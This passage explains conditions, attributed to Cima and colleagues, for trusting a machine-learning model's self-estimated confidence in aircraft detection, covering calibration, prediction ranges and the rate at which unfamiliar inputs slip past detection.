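Cima and colleagues give conditions for using such an estimate. The input has to resemble the training data, because a model's learned estimate of its own uncertainty only makes sense for such inputs. Developers also have to check the calibration carefully and correct it if necessary, for instance by rescaling the probabilities. This is especially important if other software uses the confidence to combine detections from successive images, since a few overconfident errors could then distort an aircraft's estimated track.

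The conditions are harder to meet when a model predicts a number than when it predicts a category. A network that classifies an object as a helicopter or an aeroplane produces a probability for each, but one that estimates an object's position usually produces no obvious measure of confidence. Developers can train it to give a range instead of a single value. The theory behind these ranges assumes perfect training, so Cima and colleagues want developers to verify the ranges by experiment.

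The first condition also makes self-assessment depend on another check to detect unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues ask developers to quantify how often that check will miss one. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unlike the training data and the check misses 10% of these. One image in 10,000 then reaches the model unnoticed, and calibration on familiar images does not show whether the model's confidence is reliable for that image.
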